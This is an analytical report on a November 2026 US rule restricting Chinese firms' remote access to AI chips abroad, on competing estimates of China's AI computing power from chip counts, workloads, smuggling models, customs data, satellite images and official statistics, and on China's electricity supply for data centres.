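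AnJie Broad says the rule's text does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work and data as a single system. If the threshold applies site by site, a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under it. This would work for inference but not well for a large pretraining run, which needs its chips on one fast network.

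The exception for recommendations covers systems that only rank, filter or suggest content or products, like those behind shopping sites and video feeds. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name, the amount of computing power and evidence of what it is for. A cluster that also trains a language model would not qualify, but BIS would have to find out about the training.

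BIS expects a company selling chips to a data centre to obtain the data centre's own records of its users and their owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. American cloud companies' foreign data centres must also comply. The rule also covers indirect service, such as a third-country firm training a model for a Chinese one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

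In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS said that some operators already providing covered services must have permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA. AnJie Broad says a pending application is not enough. BIS will decide each case separately and has not committed to refusing applications. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is that it makes little sense to let Tencent rent 15,000 B200s when Washington will not let it buy one. BIS adds that computing power on this scale can train and run models for weapons design and cyber-espionage. Supporters also argue that rented American chips help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones and take their customers.

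Tan writes that rented compute makes Beijing less dependent on American chip licences, so closing that route should give Washington more bargaining power. Beijing's handling of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong will test this argument once Chinese companies lose their overseas compute. Letting the chips into the mainland would support it, while continuing to keep them out would suggest that the licences gave Washington little leverage.

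Opponents say that Washington can use such a control only once, and that threatening it was more useful than imposing it. Case-by-case licensing weakens this objection, since BIS can still be strict or lenient as relations change. Retaliation is a more serious concern. When the United States extended export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China, which makes 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, restricted exports of rare earths. Renting chips to Chinese laboratories may also have let American intelligence agencies see what the laboratories were doing, though nobody outside government can say how much the agencies learned.

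Lost sales hurt data-centre owners in Southeast Asia first, then Nvidia and the banks that lent to the owners. Tan expects the region's data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, with Chinese customers using much of the capacity. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing could reduce both the revenue that repays their loans and the value of the chips that secure them. Demand from other customers would reduce the loss, because the rule does not stop owners from renting the same chips to non-Chinese companies.

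Enforcement will be hard. Tan points to shell companies, disguised internet addresses and training jobs split across several sites, and notes that American government auditors had already found BIS stretched by its checks on physical exports. The new presumption of knowledge shifts much of the enforcement work to sellers and data centres, but they lose revenue when they find a problem.

Huawei cannot supply the Chinese market now, let alone replace Nvidia in Malaysia, so the rule will probably leave many Chinese companies with less computing power in 2027. Over a longer period, it gives them a stronger reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, and the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

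Smuggling is a more immediate risk. According to National Law Review, operators had little reason to divert chips into China while they could legally sell computing power to customers there. The rule removes that alternative and may leave some owners with chips and no customers. The licence requirement for the five countries limits new supplies to them but does not remove chips already there.

Chinese companies can also legally rent computing power from data centres inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. Tan warned six months before the rule that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to use American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would close that route too.

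## Counting China's computing power from public evidence

Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much computing power the November 2026 rule on rented chips will take away from Chinese laboratories, because there is no firm public count of how much they had. Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5 per cent to about 12.5 per cent. Analysts make these estimates by adding up chips, by inferring computing power from what the chips are used to do, or by looking for evidence in customs records, satellite images and official statistics.

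### Why the published shares differ

The shares differ mostly because they include different categories of computing power. The table starts with the foreign chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully and adds one category at a time. The quantities come from Aqib Zakaria's April 2026 count in ChinaTalk, and the shares are of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Category added | H100e added | Running total | Share of world total |
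|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 463,000 | 463,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 204,000 | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

Epoch AI explains that the figure of just over 5 per cent covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers own, so it corresponds to the second row. The figure of about 10 per cent comes from a newer Epoch AI database, which uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. The database includes Chinese-made chips, and it should include smuggled chips if Chinese customs recorded their arrival. This figure most closely matches the fourth row. ChinaTalk's figure of "about an eighth" also includes rented chips, though its own numbers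 put the share closer to a seventh.

China's share of the world's AI hardware depends on whether you count chips or computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that cites Epoch AI's import data to June 2026, puts it at 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power.

Any figure for China's share of world computing power also needs a date, because the world total grows so quickly. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it nearly doubles in six months. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a total of 15 million in January, and by April Epoch AI was using 20 million. Dividing a spring count of Chinese chips by the world total for the following autumn would make China's share look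 far too small.

People sometimes drop a figure's definition when they repeat it. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. By December, 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips* was describing the 16-fold lead as one in AI computing power generally. That is inconsistent with the institute's own count, because 16 times 4.6 million is 74 million, and at 3.3-fold growth the whole world would have only about 66 million H100e at the end of 2026.

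### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's supply count has four parts, and they are not equally solid.

| Part | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | China's share of worldwide A100 sales |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Converting each chip to H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Smuggling that nobody has detected |
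| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | A multiplier for undiscovered rentals |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) matters most for the smaller Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, not far below the 600,000 of Huawei's 910B. But each T-Head chip equals 0.15 H100e, so the total is 70,500 H100e. Counts for some of the smaller companies stop at June 2025, and the smallest are missing because nobody has published their chips' specifications. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty about how much of its rated speed a Huawei chip delivers.

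The range for the total seems to come from adding the four lower ends and adding the four upper ends. The true total would fall near either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were unrelated, a 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the errors may be partly related, since laxer enforcement than analysts suppose would raise both smuggling and rentals, so the right interval is probably wider than that but narrower than the summed range.

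The count also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or are still in boxes. As the first section described, Epoch AI estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were in operation. If the same share applied to the 1.82 million H100e inside China, about 1.1 to 1.5 million would have been running at the time.

### Working back from the workloads

A day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the work that Chinese chips do. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that the counts might be on the right track.

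Corvino first estimated that running models for users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s (H100e) working continuously. Some 300 million casual chatbot users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that build on the models. To get that figure, Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, that comes to 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much as American ones. Only OpenAI's customer numbers in this calculation come from a disclosure.

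Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity spare. Corvino assumed that they work 55 per cent of the time, which turns 237,000 into an installed base of 431,000. For training, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half on the assumption that laboratories under-report, and scaled up to all of China's laboratories. The result was 298 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 71 runs of the adjusted size. A training cluster that is active for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so training needs about 128,000 chips. That brings the total to about 558,000 H100e.

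Corvino then divided the 558,000 chips by 20 per cent to get 2.8 million, which looks wrong because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. ChinaTalk describes the 20 per cent as the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment, so the number to divide should be the chips in use. That is 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

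The 20 per cent could also be the share of purchased chips that companies have put into service. Corvino's division would then be sound, but 20 per cent would be far below the 60 to 80 per cent that Epoch AI estimates for the world. At those rates the total would be between 700,000 and 930,000, so this reading doesn't support 2.8 million either.

Even without the error, the agreement with the supply count would be weak evidence, because it depended on picking 20 per cent for the final divisor. Corvino thinks anything from 10 to 30 per cent is plausible, which moves the published answer between 5.6 and 1.9 million. The corrected figure of 1.4 million happens to match the number of chips that China bought lawfully or made itself, with no smuggled or rented chips, but that match is not evidence that smuggling and renting are negligible.

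The corrected count is probably too low, because it attributes only about an eighth of the compute in use to training. OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek puts more than 70 per cent into training. If Chinese training used as much compute as Chinese inference, 474,000 H100e would be in use and the total would be about 2.4 million. The demand method can therefore give totals from under one million to well over two million. The supply count, whose largest parts come from company accounts and analysts' shipment estimates, is the better guide to chips inside China.

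### How much was smuggled

Zakaria's figure for smuggling and Epoch AI's larger one both come from Monte Carlo models. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of values and specifies which are more likely. A computer then draws a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. The method combines uncertainties well but cannot correct a badly chosen range.

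A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. Its diversion estimate starts with the twelve alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100e. To allow for doubtful cases, it counts only three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's missing chips, which leaves about 190,000. It then assumes that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate, which lowers the estimate to about 153,000.

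The next step is to divide the 153,000 by the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central value for that share is 25 per cent, which gives about 610,000, close to the 530,000 from the full diversion model. At a detection rate of 10 per cent the result is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is 190,000. These results span nearly the whole published interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate affects the estimate far more than anything known about the cases themselves. Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI drew on estimates that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and about 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. A note in the same report gives the upper end of the detection rate as 60 per cent instead of 80.

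The resale estimate uses reporters' observations of the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the chips each one sold, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or some 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that never pass through dealers. A dealer of the largest size would sell as much as seven or eight typical ones, so the result depends heavily on a few operations that reporters may have missed. This method gives 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

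Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval's lower end is higher than that of either route because the model averages a random draw from each, and extreme draws from both seldom occur together. Such averaging makes sense for independent measurements, but these routes share evidence, since five cases appear in both lists. Both also start from guesses about what nobody saw. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined interval.

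Other estimates offer less confirmation than their number suggests. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out the first model. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from that report, and Epoch AI adapted the report's model for the resale route in its own estimate.

| Estimate of smuggled H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
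|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is higher than the CNAS one because ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 smuggled chips as H100s, while CNAS assumed that about a third were the slower A100. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk (280,000 against 216,000). It also estimated about a fifth more computing power per chip on average, because it thought about half of the chips were Blackwells.

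Epoch AI says that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, but the share is 16 per cent in ChinaTalk's figures, which include rented chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's share would be 25 per cent, and replacing its smuggling estimate of 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 would raise that to 33 per cent.

New cases can change these models' estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In November 2026 The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the allegations. The price, about $31,000 a chip, is plausible for H100s and H200s. If the allegation is true, the alleged cases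 alone would exceed the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The estimated total would not necessarily double, though, because the discovery would also mean that reporters had found a larger share of the trade than before.

Procurement and trade documents record very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and found 56 chips bought through Chinese research institutions, worth $1.7 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS had earlier found $6.5 million of such purchases over several years, and it traced another $13.4 million of chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These sums total less than 0.2 per cent of what 660,000 H100 equivalents would have cost at mid-2025 smuggling prices. C4ADS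 says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The documents are more useful for identifying buyers, some of them tied to China's defence and intelligence sectors, than for measuring quantities.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Rented compute is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the hardest to check. Zakaria's model assigns a range to each known project, and the biggest variable is the cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The model adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would say.

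King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on the amount instead. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and removing what American laboratories use leaves 11 million. Adjusting for smaller owners leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies could rent that much only if no other ordinary customer rented anything, so the limit is useful mainly for showing that supply would not have been the obstacle.

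King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The two deals with published chip counts, INF Tech's and Tencent's, total about 39,000 H100e. The rest must depend on less exact reports about larger clusters, some of which may describe capacity still under construction. So 670,000 is a reasonable central guess for early 2026, but the true number could be lower.

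Later estimates put the amount of rented compute a little higher but its share of China's total much lower. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in April. It also estimated that rented clusters make up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, apparently about 1.2 million H100e. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100e are rented, also close to a fifth. Before Washington restricted such rentals, it forecast that the rented amount would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

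ChinaTalk's November article treats rented chips as central to frontier training. In the April article, Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay on the connection to China. ChinaTalk's view is better, because that delay matters little when the whole run takes place in one cluster.

### Customs records that do not match

A server that crosses a border should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

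Smuggling would produce this kind of gap. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials, who are under American pressure to stop the trade, but had little reason to deceive Chinese officials for most of those two years. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips that the shipper had declared as electric components. If those servers had reached China and been declared accurately there, they would have counted as components in Malaysia's export statistics and as servers in China's import statistics.

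A gap between two countries' trade figures can also have innocent explanations. Customs services generally credit an import to the country where a product was made, while exporters report where they are sending it. TrendForce (2025) describes assembly plants in Johor, including a Supermicro site that can ship 5,000 server racks a month. If a Johor plant sold ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore that resold them to China, China would record an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export figures at all. Trade codes are also broad, so analysts have to work with totals for computer systems of all kinds, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* shows. Differences in timing and in how countries treat freight costs usually explain smaller gaps.

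The Supermicro case implies a price of $2.5 billion for 141,000 H100e. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, which is plausible for one route. This figure cannot be added to the known cases, because both may include some of the same servers. Comparing values per kilogram would help distinguish between the explanations, since a server full of Nvidia's best chips is worth many times more than an ordinary server of the same weight.

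Serial numbers give much stronger evidence about individual machines. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had lawfully shipped the system later found in Shanghai to Malaysia as a sample unit, with the required permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. The serial numbers prove that this rack was diverted, but its 72 chips are not enough to estimate a national total.

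### Satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it needs cooling equipment, generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses dated satellite images to follow Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They show land clearing in October 2023, one building running by June 2025 and three by August 2026. Satellites record colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear, and Epoch AI uses those smears on the cooling towers as a sign that a building is running.

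Epoch AI used pictures to count and measure the cooling units, then calculated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much electricity the servers could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, says that Epoch AI checked its result against the size of the substation and of the backup generators. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales, allowing for installation time, to infer which chips were inside. It estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

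The satellite pictures are good evidence for the buildings and the cooling, but the chips are inferred. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as the inferred chips for the same electricity, so a building full of them would look the same from space but hold the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Huawei is unlikely to use Nvidia chips at its own site, but this uncertainty would be a problem at a data centre whose owner is unknown. Epoch AI also has to assume how full the racks are, and for a planned building it uses the 76 per cent reported for the surrounding district.

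Horinger accounts for 81,000 of China's several million H100e, and any count of Huawei's sales already includes its chips. Satellites are therefore better for testing a claim about one site than for producing a total. They could help to check the plans for 39 data centres in western China. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported in July 2025 that the permit documents for these sites call for more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips. That number is close to CNAS's median estimate of how many such chips reached the whole country in 2024, so either smuggling exceeded the estimate or, more probably, many of the plans were aspirational.

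### China's official figures

Beijing also publishes its own totals. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's April article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) at the end of 2025. The figure, as quoted, does not include the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones, so 1,590 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit and about 800,000 if they are 8-bit.

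Local figures do not settle whether the official figures count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. Tom's Hardware mentions a data centre in Xinjiang with an official 24,000 PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS), said to equal about 12,000 H100s, which is correct only if the figure counts 8-bit operations. Both readings can be made to fit ChinaTalk's count of 1.82 million H100 equivalents inside China, which includes smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading gives a total a little below that count, and the 8-bit reading fits if officials counted only chips in operation and left out smuggled ones.

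Official and semi-official figures also disagree. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a projection by the market researcher IDC and the Chinese server company Inspur of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9 per cent. That implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14 per cent below the government's figure of 1,590. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that an official from a state research centre, speaking at a conference in Hunan, gave 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. That implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. To reach 1,590 by December, China's computing power would have had to grow by about half in three months, then by only 63 per cent over the next nine. It is more likely that officials changed what they count.

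The same official said that China has 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, or at least 520,000 chips in total. This claim is more useful than the EFLOPS total because outsiders could in principle locate 52 large sites and compare them with satellite images. The 520,000 chips would equal about 78,000 H100e if all were H20s, or the full 520,000 if all were H100s. The chip count is a minimum for the large centres and excludes the many smaller ones.

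### What customer records would add

Almost none of this evidence covers military or surveillance use. Corvino allowed 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military work and industrial systems together, and called it the least certain number in the demand count. Chips inside China's 600 to 700 million cameras can do some of the recognition, and no count in H100-equivalents includes them. Matching people across many cameras may need data-centre chips. Military use leaves essentially no public trace. Tripling the allowance would raise the corrected demand estimate by 450,000 H100e. A supply count would include most of the chips used for these purposes if their makers reported selling them, but it could not show who uses them.

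Records of who rents and buys chips would remove more uncertainty than any further modelling. Rented compute accounts for about two-fifths of the width of ChinaTalk's range for China's total computing power, and smuggling accounts for almost as much. Cloud companies already know which customers use their machines, though a customer may hide behind a shell company. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The November 2026 rule requires some sellers to collect similar records, but only from data centres abroad.

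Sales records would also help detect smuggling. At the end of November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers so that officials could check where the chips were, according to The Rakyat Post. With that list, inspectors could compare deliveries with the machines installed, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed. Outsiders would gain less, because the records would go to governments, and neither BIS nor Malaysia is yet required to publish even the totals.

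## Electricity and data centres

Electricity is the one input to AI that China has in much greater supply than the United States. OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap", and many commentators expect abundant power to make up for China's weaker chips. Such claims often confuse three quantities. Generating capacity is the most power a country's plants could produce at once. Site power is what the grid connection, transformers and cooling at a particular data centre can support. Chip power is what the AI chips and their servers draw. China has about 4,160 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of generating capacity, while all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 would draw about 2 GW.

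### China's electricity supply and data-centre demand

The table compares the two countries, using the latest figures available for each.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Forecast growth in electricity use, 2026 | 5.5% | close to 2% |
| Electricity used by data centres | 170 billion kWh | about 180 billion kWh (2024) |
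| Data centres as a share of generation | 1.6% | about 4% |

The generation figures come from The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. China's added capacity can be calculated from official statistics in Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026), which put total capacity at 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1 per cent. The American figure of 53 GW comes from a weaker source, the blog ninetwothree, and counts only large plants and batteries. The growth forecasts come from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

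Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) puts the electricity use of China's computing centres at 170 billion kWh, and the IEA puts that of American ones at 180 billion. The American figure is well out of date. American electricity use grew 2 per cent in 2025, and data centres caused about half of that growth, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, so they probably used about 225 billion kWh that year.

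China's capacity figure overstates the power available to a new data centre. Nearly half of that capacity is solar and wind, and solar panels produce nothing at night, nor do wind turbines in still weather. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output between January and October, a third of the hours in those months. That was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier, which suggests that China is adding plants faster than it needs their output.

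The grid has much less power to spare when demand peaks. Officials measure "supply adequacy", the power the system can reliably deliver divided by the highest demand. According to the government's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, this ratio was below 1.1 in 2025, a reserve of less than 10 per cent. The plan sets a binding target of raising it above 1.1 by 2030. Demand set four national records in the summer of 2026 and peaked 50 GW above the previous year's high, according to IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*, though the grid ran without serious trouble.

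Chinese energy officials expect computing to add about 100 billion kWh of electricity demand every year until 2030, a sixth of the total growth in electricity demand, according to World Journal's *十五五算力需求飆升 中國料年增3個上海用電量*. Each year's addition is equivalent to a constant load of about 11 GW. The forecast may be too high, because five such years would add 500 billion kWh in China alone, while IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that data centres worldwide will add 465 billion kWh between 2025 and 2030. The Chinese officials may define computing more broadly, or they may be planning generously so that the grid is ready.

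### Moving data centres to the power

Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, while much of its wind, sunshine and empty land is in the west and north. In 2022 Beijing launched a programme called East Data, West Computing to move some data storage and computing to those regions. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, lists eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. One of the hubs is in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei built its Horinger campus.

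The programme began before the rush for AI chips, and much of the capacity it produced is used for ordinary computing. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, found that China had 633 large data centres in 2023 but only 60 centres built for AI. Tao notes that many western sites still mainly handle storage and general computing, while the most advanced AI facilities are in the richest cities. The number of data centres in the hubs is therefore a poor measure of AI capacity.

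The newer policies tie data centres more closely to renewable power. Under the 2026 to 2030 plan, officials will choose sites for computing and power projects together, and wind and solar farms may supply a data centre through their own line without connecting to the public grid. Local governments have a reason to favour these direct lines, because they must limit the share of wind and solar power that goes to waste, and power wasted at a direct-line project does not count towards that limit.

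Data centres can also buy power from other provinces. *China's southern power market opens* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that nine data centres in Guangdong made the first such purchases of green power in May 2026, at about 0.40 yuan ($0.06) per kWh, roughly a quarter below the local price. They bought 17.45 million kWh in total, which Horinger would use in a little over three days.

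Tao reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent to large data centres that use Chinese chips. Global Times quotes a state research institute as saying that power makes up 50 to 60 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. Operating costs normally leave out the price of the chips and buildings, so the subsidies probably matter less than that share suggests.

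Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping the Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 1.9 billion kWh, which would cost $116 million at the price the Guangdong data centres paid. Electricity would be about 8 per cent of the total annual cost, and halving its price would save 4 per cent. The subsidy may persuade a company to choose a Chinese chip that is nearly as good as the alternative, but it is too small to make up for a large gap in quality.

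### Idle centres and the official response

The central government endorsed building "moderately ahead" of demand, and local governments used subsidies to speed up construction. By Wang's account, many of the resulting centres stand idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. This and the 76 per cent rack occupancy that Epoch AI uses for Horinger could both be right, because occupancy counts every rack that has machines in it, even if those machines do very little work. If chips in the occupied racks were busy 30 per cent of the time, the district would be using about 23 per cent of its capacity.

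Some data centres are idle while laboratories badly need computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after launching Kimi K3, to keep its compute for existing ones. The idle capacity is often the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Cunningham explains that chips from different Chinese makers cannot easily work together on one training run, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats. A city that bought a thousand chips from a small designer can use them for separate jobs, such as small experiments or inference, but they are almost no help to a laboratory that needs 20,000 identical chips on a fast network.

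Xi Jinping and other senior officials have warned against overbuilding, and developers had cancelled a large number of projects by early 2026. Beijing is also trying to connect existing data centres. Introl describes a research network, opened in December 2025, that links 40 cities and is said to let distant sites work together at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that were true of pretraining, scattered idle centres could act as one large cluster, but this is hard to believe because the chips would face the same delays as in a run split between Malaysia and China. The figure is more plausible for moving data or distributing separate inference jobs among sites.

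Rising demand may do more than any policy to fill the centres. Global Times cites a state institute's estimate that Chinese models handled about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. The institute also says token prices had doubled since the second half of 2025. Prices and use rising together suggest a shortage of usable capacity, so reports of idle centres may be partly out of date.

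### How much power Huawei's chips need

Horinger is the best public example of how much power a large site with Chinese chips requires. Its first building drew an estimated 42 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) in June 2025, and the site reached 170 MW in August 2026 with three buildings running. It has 81,000 H100e, so it draws about 2.1 kW per H100e. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 216 MW by the end of 2026 and 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

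This 2.1 kW probably doesn't measure the same thing as the world average of about 0.7 kW it is commonly compared with. The average is from an Epoch AI estimate, reported by The Decoder, that 15 million H100e of chips need over 10 GW. Horinger's 170 MW is IT power, which includes the servers and network as well as the chips. An H100 can draw up to 0.7 kW alone and about 1.3 kW with its share of an eight-chip server, so the world average appears to cover little besides the chips. A fairer comparison is with Nvidia's newest chips, which use about 0.85 kW per H100e, based on the 2.5-fold efficiency advantage mentioned in the previous section.

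Neither measure includes cooling and other losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times its IT power, which would bring Horinger to around 220 MW.

Other evidence supports the 2.1 kW figure. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, or 1.8 kW per H100e. This is a weak check because Epoch AI calculated the computing power of both sites partly from assumptions about the efficiency of the same Huawei chip, the 910C. Cunningham provides a better check, estimating that 16,000 Huawei chips in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 MW, which is 1.4 kW per 910C, or 1.9 kW per H100e.

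### Can power replace chip quality?

The argument that China's electricity makes up for its weaker chips has four premises:

1. Weaker chips can do the same work if a company uses more of them and more electricity.
2. China has the electricity, in the places where it builds data centres.
3. China can get enough weaker chips to use that electricity.
4. American companies lack the electricity to use all their better chips.

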